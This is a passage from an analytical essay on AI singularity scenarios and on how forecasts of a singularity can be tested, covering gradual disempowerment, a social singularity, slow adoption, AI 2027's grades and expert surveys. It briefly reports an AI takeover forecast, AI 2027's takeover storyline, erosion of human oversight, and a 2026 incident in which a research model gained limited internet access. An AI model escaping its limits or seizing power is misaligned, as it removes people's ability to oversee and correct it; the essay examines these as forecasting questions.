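The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that AI could cause many smaller harms that gradually weaken society until some event brings about a permanent collapse. For example, an electricity grid with 15% spare capacity can survive an attack that shuts down 10% of its power stations, but if earlier attacks and missed repairs have cut the spare capacity to 5%, the same attack causes a blackout.

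Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made it hard to know what to believe, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust makes it much harder for governments to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The collapse is sudden and involves no superintelligence, though the damage leading to it builds up slowly.

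The claim that society might never recover is the weakest part of this account. Kasirzadeh defends it by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected than earlier civilisations were, and points out how quickly Covid-19 disrupted it. But connections also speed up recovery. Scientists in several countries developed Covid vaccines within a year, and most economies soon grew again. The case for a severe global crisis is therefore stronger than the case for a permanent one. The thresholds at which a society becomes fragile are still unknown, so we can't tell how close we are to one, and Kasirzadeh calls for research to find them.

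### Resistance and the social singularity

Both accounts describe how damage spreads in much more detail than how people might stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises them for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs may organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812. AI also threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly over its use. Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union's protections for workers might soften the effects of job losses, while the Chinese government can control both the technology and the public debate.

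He also expects conflict within countries. People who depend on AI for their income or become attached to it might defend it against those who have lost work or freedom because of it. In one study he cites, children formed strong bonds within days with home robots that could not speak.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose scenario includes riots, rival economic blocs and citizens who resist surveillance. But their resistance only leads to more surveillance, and the riots deepen the crisis, so opposition never improves anything. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution mainly to explain how AI police could prevent it. They have a better answer about differences between countries, arguing that competition would put any country that held back at a disadvantage.

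Both sides have some historical support. The Luddites lost, but later generations of workers won shorter hours and better conditions, largely because factories still needed them. AI might remove that bargaining power, so resistance would probably have to come early. A slow change gives people years to organise, but the need to do so may never become obvious.

Jedlička's main proposal is to separate the technological singularity from a "social singularity", a break in society that people cause because they expect the technological one. The social singularity could come before the technological one or without it. He compares such expectations to a bank run, in which customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Expecting a singularity could also prevent it, if frightened voters made governments stop AI research. To count as a social singularity, the response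 must be strong enough to "redirect the development, deployment, or governance of AI itself", so protests alone would not qualify.

Few of the restraints of 2026 clearly meet this standard. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, so it was responding to an actual incident and not just an expectation. Training then resumed with tighter security. On 29 September, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures change AI governance slightly, but if such a small change is enough, almost any new rule would count as a social singularity.

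A better example is a proposal that Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman made at the end of November. According to The Next Web, they suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Such an agreement would redirect development because of something people expected, but so far it is only a proposal. The same is true of calls for a pause. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause and a ban on superintelligence in November, after Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving.

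There are also reasons to doubt that public alarm had reached a new level. Sinha (2026) estimates in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that fears about AI safety have taken over public debate at least once a year since 2023. According to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, left-wing movements, which might have organised displaced workers, had mostly dismissed AI as a word-guessing machine.

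Expectations have probably done more to speed up AI than to restrain it. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a Federal Reserve warning that debt issued for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, five times the total for 2023. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) argues that technology leaders promote the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, and lenders who believe them could help to make it true. Jedlička's definition covers this because it allows expectations to speed up AI as well as restrain it. But many lenders may only expect profitable software, so their lending is not clear evidence of a social singularity either.

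### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that inventing better methods, developing products and adopting them happen at different speeds. A company can release a better model overnight, while a hospital may need years to change how its doctors work. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to stay in control, rather than lose it slowly or in a takeover, and more of their jobs to consist of controlling AI.

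Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that self-improvement would not overturn this picture, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. A system that redesigned itself to be better at medicine, for instance, would still need permission to prescribe drugs. The guide also stresses that a normal technology can have serious and unpredictable effects. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for comparing public narratives about AI, accordingly treats "AI Normalcy" and "AI Denial" as different positions.

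Slow adoption does not protect people from every danger. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in May 2026, in a newsletter named after the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to change. They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict what companies can release. For example, a hospital that can quickly restore its computers after an attack is safer whether or not the attacker used AI.

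In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They called AI transformative, expected it to keep improving quickly and took seriously the prospect that it would automate AI research, but did not assume this would lead to superintelligence. They still argued that the pace of AI's effects would depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. They saw a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They urged governments to reform their institutions and called society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that detailed plans exist for building superintelligence but hardly any for preparing society to absorb it.

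The economic evidence so far mostly supports scenarios without a sudden break. In a 2026 McKinsey survey cited by Arab News, only 37% of respondents said AI was contributing to their operating profits. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks the job figures fit these scenarios too, noting that employment and wages are still rising even for radiologists, whose work once seemed easy to automate. However, he considers recursive self-improvement the main challenge to this view.

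The comparison with electricity may also be too reassuring. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from it because they had to redesign their factories. A new company could give most of its work to AI from the start and take customers from older firms before they finish adapting. AI laboratories can also adopt their own tools immediately, so their research could speed up, as METR found at Anthropic, long before hospitals adopt AI. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to expect gradual economic effects than gradual progress in AI.

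Kulveit and colleagues could accept that adoption will take decades, but they disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether people will stay in control. That depends partly on whether human oversight saves firms money. Suppose a supervisor costs a firm $100,000 a year and prevents AI errors that would cost $300,000, so the firm has a reason to keep the supervisor. If better AI cuts the cost of those errors to $50,000, the firm saves money by letting the supervisor go. Laws could still require firms to keep people in charge or to pay for harm to others, but competition would give firms a reason to lobby against such laws.

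### If progress levels off

AI's capabilities might also follow an S-shaped curve and level off. Companies could run out of useful data, electricity or money, or today's methods could reach their limits. Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* describes the view of the psychologist Alison Gopnik and others that language models resemble writing or libraries. On this view, they learn from what people have written instead of from the world, so they should be poor at discovering anything new about the world. The proofs of autumn 2026 show that AI can make discoveries in mathematics, but they answer only part of the argument because mathematicians do not need to observe the world.

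AI capabilities showed little sign of levelling off by December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that scores rose rapidly in 2025 in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising in November 2026. Individual tests are a poor guide because their scores cannot exceed 100% and so must eventually level off.

Better evidence would be several new generations of models that used much more computing power but improved less than their predecessors, on tests where scores were still far from the maximum. If the yearly gain on the Epoch index fell from about 14 points to 7, then 3.5, and kept halving, the score would never rise more than 14 points above November's record. One slow year would not be enough, because a new method can speed progress up again, as reasoning models seem to have done in 2024. Progress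 could also stall because lenders lost confidence, but it might resume if lending recovered.

The consequences depend on the level at which AI stops improving. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still could not do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish. If AI levelled off there, employers would continue to need people, and gradual disempowerment would probably stop partway. But if it levelled off slightly above the human level in almost every job, the whole argument of Kulveit and colleagues would still apply, because it requires AI workers to be cheap and capable but not to keep improving.

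### Whether a slow transformation is a singularity

None of these scenarios requires an intelligence explosion or the extremely fast progress of Bostrom's Verticality. Several of them still fit other definitions on Sandberg's list:

| Scenario | Definition it fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Phase transition | Institutions come to run without people |
| Accumulating harms | Complexity disaster | An interconnected society becomes fragile and breaks down |
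| Social singularity | Phase transition, if society reorganises itself | Expectations cause the change, whether or not the machine arrives |
| Slow adoption | Accelerating change, loosely understood | The economy and society change along with technology |
| Levelling off | Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up |

Definitions based on superintelligence don't specify how fast the change must happen. If machines took fifty years to surpass people in nearly every field, that would still count as a singularity. Eden's definition could allow such a slow change too, since his turning point in history may last several decades, but it also requires acceleration.

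A break in history can be gradual. People took thousands of years to adopt farming, and nobody who lived through the change could have dated it. But eventually the population was too large to feed by hunting, so people could not go back. By this standard, gradual disempowerment would be a singularity, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be permanent. Slow adoption of AI would not be one as long as people could still change course. Altman's phrase "gentle singularity" might encourage us to call it one, but then electricity would be a singularity too. Arab News uses "post-AI" to mean a time, perhaps around 2040, when people take AI for granted as they now take electricity, which is almost the opposite of a world after a singularity.

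RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* argues that slow change has already produced a superintelligence. On this view, AI is "oozing" into daily life, and the world's models and agents can together do things that no single model can. But the world's calculators and telephones can also do things together that no single device can. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires a system to be more capable than large organisations of people, and widespread use does not make these systems that capable.

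## How forecasts of a singularity are tested

People who disagree about whether a slow transformation counts as a singularity will also disagree about whether a forecast of one came true. A clear definition solves that problem, but it is harder to judge how reliable the forecasters are, because no singularity has happened before. We usually judge forecasters by their records. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days when a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, we can trust her percentages. Nobody can build up such a record for an event that happens at most once.

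One outcome is also weak evidence of which forecaster was better. Suppose Ann gives a 10% chance of a singularity by 2030 and Ben gives 50%. If it doesn't happen, someone who trusted them equally beforehand should favour Ann by only 1.8 to 1 (90% divided by 50%), because Ben also thought that outcome quite likely. If it does happen, they should favour Ben by 5 to 1.

Warnings are even harder to score. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, and a frightening enough forecast may prevent the event it describes. Lifland and colleagues deal with the second problem by assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. That assumption is sensible, but if somebody does slow AI down, the forecasts cannot be scored as right or wrong.

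### Predictions with dates

Some singularity forecasts have already passed their dates. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes one by the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The date on which the population equation reaches infinity, 13 November 2026, has also passed.

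Good made a more careful forecast in 1965. He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He defined the machine, set a deadline and gave a rough probability, so we can say that the forecast failed. But if Good meant 60%, he would expect forecasts like this to be wrong four times in ten, so one miss is not strong evidence of bad judgement.

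In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. A forecast that always places the event thirty years in the future can never be shown to be wrong.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and the second date is four years away. Musk would say the singularity has already happened, but by Good's standard it has not. If it has not come by 2031, it may still be hard to say how much that should count against Vinge, because "surprised" could mean that he gave a late arrival a 20% chance or a 2% chance.

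Vinge also predicted that, if the singularity were not coming, improvements in computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling until at least 2014, so his forecast passed this test. But chip makers kept up the doubling partly by spending far more on research, so it is better evidence for his dates than for his mechanism. He also expected automation to cause true technological unemployment as the singularity approached, but that had not clearly happened by December 2026.

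Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He made the first forecast easier to test by betting the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which it must convince human judges that it is a person. The second forecast will be hard to score even in 2045, because nobody knows how to measure the millionfold increase in intelligence he predicts. His forecast that tiny robots will connect brains to computers during the 2030s is more useful as a test, since we will know by 2040 whether it was right.

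### Surveys of AI researchers

Instead of relying on one person's date, AI Impacts has asked large numbers of AI researchers when they expect machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the newest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table gives the year by which researchers thought there was a 50% chance:

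| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The date researchers forecast moved twelve years closer between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. They were evidently responding to events, which is reasonable, but it also means their earlier dates were not very informative.

The wording of a survey question can change the forecast by decades. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task better than people was 2042, but the date for their being able to do every occupation was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation, and at least one of these dates cannot be a considered forecast. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

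The sample has limits too. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, using 19,874 email addresses. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The respondents all answered well before the mathematical results of 2026.

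Researchers in the survey also gave, on average, an 18% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. These figures include outcomes in which people survive without any influence, although they are often quoted as the chance of extinction.

In its survey rounds up to 2023, AI Impacts asked directly about the intelligence explosion. It described an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years, and asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. In each round, a majority said the chance was about even or better. That majority includes people who were undecided, so not all of it is support for the argument.

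A smaller survey seems to show much more agreement, but it is good evidence only that experts take the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion seriously, not that they expect it to work. According to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), all but two of 25 AI experts said in 2025 that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called this a severe and urgent risk. Someone who gave an explosion a 5% chance could agree with both statements.

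Conditional questions can show whether forecasters who agree about when AI will automate research disagree about what would follow. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. They asked how much progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. A sample of 18 people is too small to generalize from.

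### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth round, which was about the claim that progress in AI research could speed up further progress. The questions covered AI research, technology companies' hiring and value, and data centre construction. Such questions are useful because their answers will be known long before any intelligence explosion would happen.

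The panel's eighth round, in April and May 2026, included a question about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as those professionals. AGI counts as having arrived when a majority of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

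The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did arrive, expected it in 2050. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives, the overall chance of AGI by then is roughly half of 80%, or 40%. On the same assumption, experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, or about 60% overall. The overall chance therefore passes 50% only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a slightly earlier conditional date, 2047.

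The panel also forecast how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Examples on the scale include electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Level 10 is the closest to Vinge's idea of the singularity, which he compared to the rise of human life on Earth. Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups thought level 8 was most likely, and Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity. But both groups had raised their expectations since the summer of 2025, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

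One of the panel's predictions almost came true before the round closed. Experts expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the round began. On 8 May, with three days left to answer, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Who has been right so far

Forecasters can build a record on short-term questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts to predict the risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well. Their scores therefore give little reason to prefer one group's view of 2050 to the other's.

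The results are different for forecasts about AI alone. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. His own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

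This is a good reason to take the companies' leaders more seriously than many people did. But all these forecasts cover the same period of fast progress, when anyone who habitually expects fast progress will look like a good forecaster. For most of the twentieth century, the same habit would have led to very inaccurate forecasts, as it did for Good.

Forecasters can also overestimate one kind of progress while underestimating another. In a survey by the AI Digest, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, people predicted AI progress for 2025. They expected the best score on a coding benchmark to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading companies to earn only about half of what those companies actually earned. A forecast of a singularity usually depends on judging both what AI will be able to do and how much difference it will make.

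### Why detail makes a story less likely

Every detail added to a story makes it less probable, even though a detailed story often seems more believable than a bare prediction. Suppose a story has seven steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of the whole story happening is then 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

Even professional forecasters can judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one of the events in it. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario could happen only if relations were suspended.

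The opposite mistake is to conclude that the ending of *AI 2027* is improbable because the story as written is improbable. The 21% is the chance of that particular story, and other stories could end the same way. For example, if four mutually exclusive stories each have a 10% chance and all end in an AI takeover, together they give a takeover a 40% chance.

Scenarios written as stories are useful because they force forecasters to make specific claims. *AI 2027* complains that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and tries to give numbers wherever possible, while acknowledging that it describes only one possible future. A story also has to explain how each year leads to the next, so readers can see which step they reject.

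A story's date also needs careful reading, because the most likely year for an event can come well before the median date, as it did for these writers. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median date is the end of 2030, when the cumulative chance reaches 50%.

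### How *AI 2027* has fared

The team treats its story as a measuring stick. It compares events with the story, estimates how fast the world is moving along the same path, and adjusts its forecasts to match. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the results for the first year, including these:

| Subject | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
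| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the team estimated that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the story's pace. In the story, the rise to superintelligence lasts all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the team moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

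The 65% depends on how the team combined the results. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but almost half of those predictions were about computing power, so the team reasonably averaged over categories instead. The result for the length of coding tasks was less clear. Progress was slightly ahead of the team's original model but at only two thirds of the pace in its published graph. The two comparisons differ because the graph contained an error.

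The written predictions did better. As predicted, early AI agents struggled to find users in 2025, and coding agents began to change how programmers work. But some of these predictions were easy, and the team admits that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when the story came out.

An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favourable. It found that everything the story had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and concluded that the world was only a month behind. But the story had come out in April, so its first five months had taken six. At that pace, an event two years into the story would happen about five months late. The check also acknowledges that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

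By August 2026, the team had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. AI's contribution to research speed had been one of the items furthest behind the story in February, but METR's later assessment of Anthropic put it ahead. The reversal may be real, but nobody can measure this contribution well, and the team had already lowered its estimate of the early 2025 level.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the scenario is much further from reality than these grades suggest. On real work inside the companies, AI was 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that the original scenario overestimated this task length by a factor of more than 100.

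Part of the gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a gap of at least tenfold, or more than three doublings. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, AI would close the remaining gap in little more than a year. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either the story or METR's trend implied. This is the strongest evidence against the story so far, because its plot depends on AI doing real research, not just passing tests.

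None of the grades covers the most important part of the story, the intelligence explosion and the takeover, which come later. The predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, and a forecaster could be very good at predicting next year's revenue but quite wrong about a superhuman AI's goals.

### Forecasts in late 2026

People who follow AI closely still expected very different futures at the end of 2026, but some of the differences came from what they were predicting:

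| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
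| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI, as a majority of the panel judges it | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Patel made his forecasts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Erdil, an AI researcher, gave his forecasts in a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November. Erdil's two forecasts are consistent, because he could think an early explosion is possible but unlikely and expect automation to take much longer without one. He disagrees with Lifland and colleagues, who give a similar kind of AI at least a 35% chance a year earlier.

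Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, gave his warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He also said on Patel's podcast that a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi. Different listeners may take "high risk" or "possible" to mean very different probabilities. His forecast also depends on more conditions than the others do, since the AI would have to be both able and inclined to take power.

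The most confident forecasts have changed the most. In April 2025, Lifland's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually every task was 2031. In January 2026, it was 2035. Ten months later, he and his colleagues thought such AI might well arrive before 2028. Forecasters are right to respond to evidence, but revisions this large show that the evidence can support almost any date in the next decade.

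Lifland and colleagues took METR's assessment to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their own model, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4%, even with their most aggressive assumptions. They therefore tried several other methods, which put the first event in the table between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods use the same recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If METR is wrong about the speed-up, several of them will be wrong too.

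thezvi thinks that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when the companies first described their own progress. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a fully automated researcher existed by the end of 2028. This is a useful thing to say, because it tells readers when to start doubting him.

### The case against inevitability

Some writers avoid probabilities by treating the singularity as inevitable. Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that this belief comes more from a view of history than from knowledge of computers. The belief depends on whether intelligence can exist outside living things, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows in the long run. An engineer who understands today's AI may know little about the last two. Fisher and Severini therefore want historians and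 others outside the field to count as experts.

People who expect AI to transform society have been called "transformationalists" and divided into strong and weak versions. Vinge is classed as strong. In 1983 he was more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would come, and a decade later he added that competition would drive people to build superhuman machines whatever the danger. Bostrom is classed as weak because his forecast holds only if technology keeps advancing and superintelligence is possible, and he guarantees neither.

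Kurzweil's version is the hardest to test. He accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but expects a new one to take over each time, so that overall progress stays exponential. If computer chips stopped improving, he could say that a successor would come. Only a long wait with no successor would count against his forecast, and he does not say how long that wait would have to be.

Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in inevitability can encourage a race, because a company that is sure somebody will build superintelligence has a strong reason to build it first. Their criticism is effective against the claim that a singularity is inevitable, which requires showing that nothing could prevent one, but much less so against a forecaster who gives a 30% chance and explains why. Showing where a belief came from does not show that it is false, and sceptics also rely on assumptions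 about history, such as that new technologies always spread slowly.

### A checklist for forecasts

A forecast of a singularity is worth testing if it includes five things:

1. A defined event. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* had to make the prediction more precise before anyone could prove it wrong. On that reading, it gave the prediction about a 6% chance.
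2. A mechanism. Adams had a curve but no good reason why coal should predict the progress of thought. A forecaster who names a feedback loop gives others something to measure.
3. A probability. "Likely" and "high risk" let a forecaster claim success whatever happens.
4. A date. It should be a calendar year, for the reason Platt gave Vinge.
5. Signs that would count against it, preferably ones that could appear well before the date. Redwood Research wished that Anthropic had made such intermediate predictions.

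Altman's claim that the world is already in the singularity includes a date, but no probability, observable outcome, mechanism, or conditions for revising it. A testable version might give a 40% chance that, by the end of 2028, some AI company will go six months without a person choosing any of its experiments, while its models improve at least as fast as they did in 2026. The mechanism would be AI software research that speeds itself up. The forecaster would promise to lower the 40% if people were still choosing most experiments at the end of 2027, or if each new model improved less than the last even though more AI researchers had worked on it.
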